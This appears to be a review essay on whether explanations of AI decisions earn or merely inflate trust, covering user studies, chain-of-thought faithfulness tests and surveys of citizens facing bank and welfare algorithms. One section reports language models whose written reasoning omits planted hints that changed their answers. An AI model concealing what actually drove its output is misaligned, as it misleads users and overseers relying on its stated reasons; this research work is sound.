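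In about 65% of cases, people said they had based their rating on the explanation. In those cases, their trust was almost identical for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59). Fan and colleagues emphasize this result, but it partly reflects how they sorted the answers. People who spotted a mistake would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge, so those who said they had relied on the explanation would mostly be people who had missed it. The overall gap of 0.37 between right and wrong answers is a better guide. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added.

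People's trust depended heavily on how hard the question was. On easy questions, they rated their trust in wrong answers at 3.69 on average and in right ones at 4.98. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. They also trusted wrong answers more in biology and health, where wrong answers averaged 5.10 and right ones 4.76. Many people would want an AI's help with these subjects because they can't easily check the answers themselves. Trust fell by only about 0.2 points over the 40 questions, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

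### When a model writes its own reasons

A language model's written reasons can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. *Lie to Me* recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues swayed models' answers by adding a bias to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the bias. Chua and Evans later used the same approach in a test with planted hints.

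In early 2026, *Lie to Me* tested whether 12 models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Depending on the model, the step-by-step reasoning acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of these hints. By a keyword count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final answer that users read did so in about 28.6%. Final answers are usually shorter, so some omissions are expected. But a bank that used such a model to write refusal letters would probably send applicants only the final text.

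These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. Searching for phrases that referred to the hint gave 74.4%, and adding a panel of language models to that search gave 82.6%. A stricter method, in which a language model judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method gave 97.3% and the stricter method 53.9%. One model ranked first by the panel method and seventh by the stricter one.

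Published faithfulness scores for DeepSeek-R1 alone include 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%. The studies also used different questions and prompts, so the counting method explains only part of the spread. A company that wanted to advertise its model as faithful could still choose a test that gives it a high score.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a lower figure. In tests of 11 leading models in December 2025, the models mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. However, this counts every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect and a faithful account could reasonably leave it out. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

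Mehta also instructed models to look for hints and report them. The models then mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but on a separate set of questions without hints, they appeared to report one 68.2% of the time. A false-report rate that high would make the instruction nearly useless as a safeguard, but the true rate could be much lower. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so the search might have counted "I see no hints" as a report.

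Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, which means the reasoning had contributed to the answer. They also let models try several times, and one small model mentioned a professor's suggestion in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata.

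The difference between an incomplete explanation and an unfaithful one doesn't help a refused applicant much, because either way the letter leaves out the postcode. Each applicant also gets only one letter rather than 16.

The most encouraging evidence comes from tasks that a model can't do without writing the steps down. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters as they swapped places, writing out the new order after each swap. Xin then changed one of the written steps and let the model continue. In one family of models, the answer followed the altered step less than a fifth of the time in the smallest models and at least 97% of the time in the largest. Without writing the steps, even the capable models did no better than guessing with four or more swaps.

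The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models, which can do far more without writing out their reasoning. A loan recommendation is also a different kind of task, because a model can give one immediately, and the recommendation need not depend on the reasons that come with it.

### Who gains from being trusted

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes five purposes of explanations, beginning with getting people to accept and adopt a system. It also warns that companies can exploit their freedom to choose among several correct explanations.

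Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request, but deliberately doesn't tell her that it would have approved a man. They also imagine a carmaker that blames a self-driving car's accident on the road conditions and leaves out the car's delayed braking. They don't estimate how common such behaviour is.

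A company could mislead people without meaning to. Suppose the developers of the bail model had produced the three summaries automatically, confirmed that each agreed with the model in over 97% of cases, and kept the one that people trusted most. They would have chosen the summary that left out race and gender, because 88% of students trusted the model after reading it, compared with 10% for the summary that included them. They could have done this without lying or even noticing that race was missing. Companies mostly decide for themselves what explanations are for, and a company that judges explanations by trust scores will tend to select the most persuasive ones.

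This is the danger in *trust enforcement*, which means pushing people to trust a system. *Trust empowerment* means giving people what they need to decide for themselves, even if they then trust the system less. The bail experiment suggests a way to tell the two apart, by comparing people who read the explanation with people who see how the system actually works. Students who read the summary that included race were about as willing to deploy the model as students who saw the model itself (10% and 9.1%). Students who read the most persuasive summary were far more willing, yet that summary would have ranked best of the three if judged only by a trust questionnaire.

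It is still reasonable to care about trust. Martens and colleagues describe a credit officer who ignores a useful model because its charts are confusing. But this justifies increasing trust only in systems that deserve it, which a company can do by publishing how often the system is right and for whom. If the company's goal is trust itself, rewriting the explanation will often be easier than fixing the model.

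### How well the safeguards work

Whether faithfulness tests help depends on which test is used. Comparing a summary's decisions with the model's would not have caught the misleading bail summaries, but changing a defendant's race and checking whether the model's output changed might have. There is no agreed test for written reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness may not improve its score on others.

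Eiband and colleagues propose an easy check for trust experiments: comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. If real and empty explanations raise trust equally, the content of the real ones can't be the reason. Researchers who only compare an explanation with none can't tell whether its content or its mere presence raised trust.

Another proposal is to use models that people can read directly. The bail experiment is a small test of this, because the model was a list of rules, and nearly all the students who read it rejected it. But the rules mentioned race explicitly. If they had used postcodes instead, the students might not have realised that the postcodes stood in for race.

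People may also be harder to mislead if they can ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. But the group was small, and these students had already taken part in the survey about which inputs a bail model should avoid, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

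The case for outside auditors rests more on reasoning than on experiments. An auditor with access to a model can change one input at a time and compare results across groups, which an applicant who has only a letter can't do. In CK's dispute with the Austrian credit agency, a court noticed that the agency's account didn't match the profiling behind the refusal. Martens and colleagues support legal proposals to make developers disclose the risks of their explanations to regulators in advance. Neither they nor the experiments show how many misleading explanations this would prevent. An auditor chosen and paid by the company might also hesitate to report misleading explanations.

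The evidence on whether knowledge protects people is mixed. In Fan and colleagues' study, when participants said they had relied on what they already knew, they rated wrong answers 4.47 on average and right ones 5.76, a much larger gap than when they said they had relied on the explanation. But this comparison has the same sorting problem, since noticing a mistake can lead people to credit their own knowledge. Participants also credited their own knowledge for only about a fifth of the wrong answers.

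By contrast, Danry and colleagues found that participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. These participants may have been overconfident, and neither study tested what people knew. A high score on a test of careful thinking didn't protect people either. Participants were less convinced by deceptive explanations of false headlines when the argument was illogical, which suggests that training in logic might help. But someone who checks only the logic will still accept a valid argument that starts from a false claim.

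## Does explaining AI decisions raise citizens' trust?

Most experiments so far show people an AI's answers on a screen. Citizens usually have no recommendation to accept or reject, because an agency or a bank decides something about them, often without telling them that it used software. Researchers therefore can't measure how much citizens rely on the AI, and mostly ask how far they trust the algorithm, the official or the institution behind it. In these studies, citizens who get reasons for a decision tend to report more trust, but they also care about who runs the system, whether they can appeal, and whether anyone will listen to their circumstances.

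### Giving reasons or giving access

A government can be open about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it (accessibility) or by giving people reasons for its decisions (explainability). Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared the two in survey experiments, where people read about an imaginary case whose details varied from person to person.

In one case, the government refuses a visa application, a decision that leaves officials little discretion because the rules largely determine the result. In the other, the government suspects someone of welfare fraud, which requires much more judgement. People then rated how trustworthy they found the decision-making, which measures their trust rather than actual trustworthiness.

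Giving reasons for a decision raised trust more than making the algorithm accessible did. Someone who has just lost a visa might be able to act on a reason, but can do very little with an algorithm that experts may inspect. Transparency also raised trust in the human decision-maker to some extent, so an agency that explains its software may improve its staff's reputation. The effects were not robust across the two cases, visas and welfare, so an agency can't assume that what works in one will work in the other.

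Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, repeated the experiment in China. Giving reasons again raised trust. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that access was still important, and the effects were larger when officials had more discretion. FORRT's replication database entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* lists the outcome as "mixed", which is fair, although the main finding held up. The two experiments could disagree about access just because different people took part, even if the true effect is the same in both countries.

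The finding about discretion makes sense. A traveller whose passport is about to expire can probably guess why the government refused the visa, but someone suspected of fraud may not know whether the software reacted to a missing form or a recent change of address.

In both of Grimmelikhuijsen's cases the decision goes against the citizen, so they can't show whether the outcome matters more than the explanation. To test this, a researcher would also have to tell some people that the visa was granted, and give reasons to half of each group. The closest evidence is Kizilcec's small study of online learners. Among those who got only one sentence with their grade, disappointed learners reported much less trust than the rest, and explaining the procedure closed only about 60% of that gap. The bad news therefore had a larger effect than the explanation, but Kizilcec could not assign disappointment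 at random, and learners who expect too much may differ from others in ways that also affect trust.

### When the suspicion is real

People who read about an imaginary fraud case have no benefits at stake, unlike welfare applicants screened by a real system. Amsterdam tried such a system, Smart Check, which used municipal records such as addresses, income and family composition to give welfare applications a risk score. Staff then examined the high-risk ones more closely. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the system disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city suspended it after mounting criticism.

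Honest explanations might well have lowered trust in Smart Check. An applicant who learned that having children raised their score would have had good reason to trust the system less.

De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2021), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, argue that governments often face this difficulty because they use algorithms on problems where people dispute both the facts and the norms. Someone who thinks having children should never make a person a suspect won't be reassured by learning exactly how much weight the algorithm gave it.

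### Is any explanation enough?

Explanations raised trust in two experiments on a police system that makes recommendations to citizens. In the second, with 1,005 participants, Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues tested a "directive" explanation, which tells people what to do to get the result they want, much as a counterfactual does for a refused loan applicant (*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, 2025). They conclude that explanations in any form strengthened people's trusting beliefs, intentions and trust-related behaviour.

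The behavioural result is valuable because explanations raised only the questionnaire scores in the earlier experiment with a transport assistant. But two groups of about 500 people are usually enough to detect an effect as small as 0.18 standard deviations, so the effect may be statistically clear but small.

Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that citizens may trust the recommendations more because they see the government making an effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This reaction is somewhat reasonable, since an agency that takes the trouble to explain itself is treating people with respect and may be more careful in other ways too. But it would also let an agency gain trust with an empty explanation, as the meal-planning app seemed to do. A personal explanation is also a weaker sign of care than it used to be, now that a language model can write a letter to every applicant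 at almost no cost.

In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) studied people further removed from any particular decision. They surveyed nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person evaluated six systems, one from each of finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of the systems, and the researchers tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation.

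The explanations made people modestly more willing to let the systems make decisions. Most of this gain went along with a better attitude towards the systems, and less of it with changes in beliefs about them, so the explanations may have improved people's feelings about the systems more than their understanding. People remained concerned about privacy, which is reasonable because explaining how a system works doesn't give them more control over their data.

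These explanations also described systems in general, rather than giving the specific reasons a refused applicant needs. They were much like the information that European law requires companies to provide before any decision. A bank can't infer from this experiment how applicants would react to specific reasons for a refusal.

### A tool that researchers made

Studies of tools in real use are rarer. *eRollin' On Green* (Cech and Wagner, 2019) describes one from Aspern Seestadt, a district of Vienna. Residents worked with a local mobility laboratory to create a digital platform that showed each person their carbon footprint. The platform included explanations of its data sources, calculations and possible limitations.

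According to the summary in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, residents appreciated these explanations, but the details did not notably affect their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking to profit from it.

This way of deciding makes some sense. Hardly anyone can check a carbon calculation, but most people can ask whether its makers would gain from getting it wrong. A company that sells electric scooters, for example, might want scooter trips to look cleaner than they are. But honest researchers also make mistakes, and people who trust their motives may not look for errors.

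A case study of one tool can't show how residents would have reacted to the same tool from a company. The residents had also helped create it, which alone could have raised their trust. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), a Swiss study of open-source AI for civic uses, proposes that people who shape a system's goals come to trust it, and that this trust encourages them to keep contributing. The Vienna project is compatible with this idea, but the residents attributed their trust to who had made the tool.

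The stakes were also low, because the footprint tool made no decisions about anybody and residents who distrusted it could ignore it. A refused applicant can't ignore the bank's network, and knows that the bank has a financial interest in the decision. The bank can't have a university's motives, but it could let independent researchers test the network and publish their findings. If people in Vienna are typical, this might raise trust more than a longer refusal letter would.

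### Asking for an exception

Sometimes people understand a decision but want the institution to make an exception. Suppose the applicant's income fell to £30,000 because they spent half the year caring for a sick child, and they have since returned to full-time work. The bank truthfully writes that their income was too low. The applicant has no error to point out, because the data are correct and the network applied its criteria properly, but they still have a good argument for the loan.

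This applicant needs what Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, call "negotiability", the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the established criteria. The idea came from five three-hour workshops in late 2019 with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the United States. Participants heard an introduction to AI, then discussed imaginary systems for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit or helping the police. The systems differed mainly in accuracy and in how open they were to explanation, appeal or oversight.

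Participants did want explanations. One American said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Others wanted explanations to expose discrimination in hiring, help doctors learn from what a system had noticed, or show people how to improve a credit score. But they saw little need for explanations of straightforward decisions, such as a fine for running a red light. This agrees with the finding in China that transparency matters more when officials have more discretion.

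Many participants thought decisions would be negotiable only with a human. They saw AI as rigid and worried that it would ignore a family emergency. One person described a child falling out of a tree and the medical bills upsetting the family's finances. Another imagined a bank manager in the Old West who would lend to someone because he knew the family.

Some participants valued human inconsistency. One had received different answers from a credit card company by calling at different times of day, which wouldn't work with a consistent machine. People in one German group feared that if every employer used the same system, a person it rejected once would never get a job. A few participants preferred a less accurate system in some situations because they expected its decisions to be easier to overturn.

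This kind of flexibility can also lead to unfair treatment. A manager who is free to lend to families he knows is also free to turn away families he doesn't, and American lenders once used their discretion to refuse whole districts. People with the time and confidence to call twice would benefit most. Woodruff and colleagues note that institutions automate decisions partly to remove such inconsistency and bias, but think it worth exploring whether institutions can meet the need for flexibility in another way. A bank could, for instance, publish its grounds for making exceptions, have a trained person consider each request, and report how many it grants in each postcode.

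The workshops are good evidence of what people might want and why, but 60 people can't show how common a view is. Woodruff and colleagues also exaggerated some of the differences between the systems to encourage discussion, and most participants had little experience of such systems. They did not measure whether people would trust a negotiable system more. Six of the 11 authors worked at Google, which has an interest in how the public sees AI. Some participants would probably describe AI as less rigid today, now that anyone can discuss a family emergency with a chatbot. But that discussion won't help the applicant unless the bank allows a person or system to depart from its criteria.

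### What people say would make them comfortable

In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute asked 3,513 UK residents what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulation came first, with 72%, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing against an AI's decisions came second, with 65%, while 61% chose information about how an AI had made a decision about them.

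Explanations were less popular than laws and appeals, but respondents could choose as many options as they liked, so the gaps don't mean that people want one instead of another. The three shares add up to 198%, so respondents chose about two of the three on average, and at least 33% chose both laws and explanations. The options also overlap, since a law can require explanations and an explanation often makes an appeal possible.

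The question was also about comfort, which is not quite the same as trust, and people had to predict their own reactions. The survey therefore shows only what people expect would reassure them, whereas an experiment can show whether people who receive reasons report more trust than people who don't.

The institutes also asked what worried people about particular uses of AI. The table shows the three concerns people chose most often for each of three uses.

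| Use of AI | Most common concern | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | Ignoring individual differences (59%) | Too much reliance on technology (57%) | Lack of transparency (54%) |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | Too much reliance on technology (60%) | Ignoring individual differences (60%) | Lack of transparency (54%) |
| Estimating cancer risk from a scan | Too much reliance on technology (64%) | Unclear who is accountable for mistakes (50%) | Lack of transparency (41%) |

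The most common concern about loans is that a system will not take account of people's individual circumstances, and the workshop participants said something similar. A clear explanation of how the system applied its usual criteria won't remove that worry. Transparency was a more common concern for loans and welfare than for cancer scans, which fits the juries' greater interest in explanations outside medicine.

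Many of these answers must be first impressions, because only 24% of people had heard of AI that assesses loan repayment and only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare. Many people were still concerned about AI in welfare, and their share rose from 44% to 59% between the two surveys.

Half of the respondents said they did not feel that decisions about AI reflected their views and values, and 27% said they did. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the Institute, warned of a public backlash. The press release attributes this risk to the gap between public expectations and the government's failure to legislate. Explaining a single decision better would not close that gap.

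### Why users are a poor guide to the public

In *What the UK Thinks About AI*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) distinguish active use of AI from passive exposure to it. In active use, people choose a tool, such as a chatbot, and usually control when and how they use it. In passive exposure, an institution uses AI to decide something about them, and they can see and control very little of the process. Most experiments on explanations are closer to active use, while loan applicants and welfare claimants are passively exposed.

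In the Institute's survey of 3,727 UK adults, which Ipsos carried out in mid-2025, 56% of people who didn't use AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. Gilbert and Zandermann describe a spiral in which people who trust AI use it more, and people who use it more come to trust it. But the survey took place at a single time, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from using AI and how much from who chooses to use it. Even if using a chatbot makes people more positive about AI, they don't learn from it whether their council's fraud software is fair.

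Users also get feedback that citizens lack. A loan officer who sees hundreds of recommendations can eventually check them against borrowers' repayments, and may learn when to ignore the network. An applicant usually sees one decision and, if the bank refuses the loan, never finds out whether they would have repaid it. They have to judge the system mainly by the explanation, the outcome and what they already think of the bank.

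Gilbert and Zandermann argue that public trust depends on confidence in the intentions behind an AI system as well as in its competence. Experiments on users are mostly about competence, because participants have no reason to doubt the experimenter's motives, but in Vienna people's trust came largely from their view of the makers' intentions. An explanation of how the bank's network weighed income and debts may convince an applicant that the network works, but it gives little evidence of whether the bank chose its criteria fairly.

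Explanations also reach few people. Suppose lenders send explanations to 5% of adults in a year, and each recipient's trust rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If nobody else hears about the explanations, adults' average trust rises by only 0.015 standard deviations, which hardly any survey could detect. A bank could therefore find in an experiment that explanations in its refusal letters raise recipients' trust, without noticeably changing public trust in AI lending.

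News of a failure can reach people who never had any contact with the system. Gilbert and Zandermann give the example of SyRI, which the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud until a court found that it had combined people's data unlawfully. The court warned of a "chilling effect", meaning that people who lack confidence in the safeguards will be less willing to share their data. (The paper also blames SyRI for false accusations against about 26,000 people, but that figure belongs to a separate Dutch scandal over childcare benefits.)
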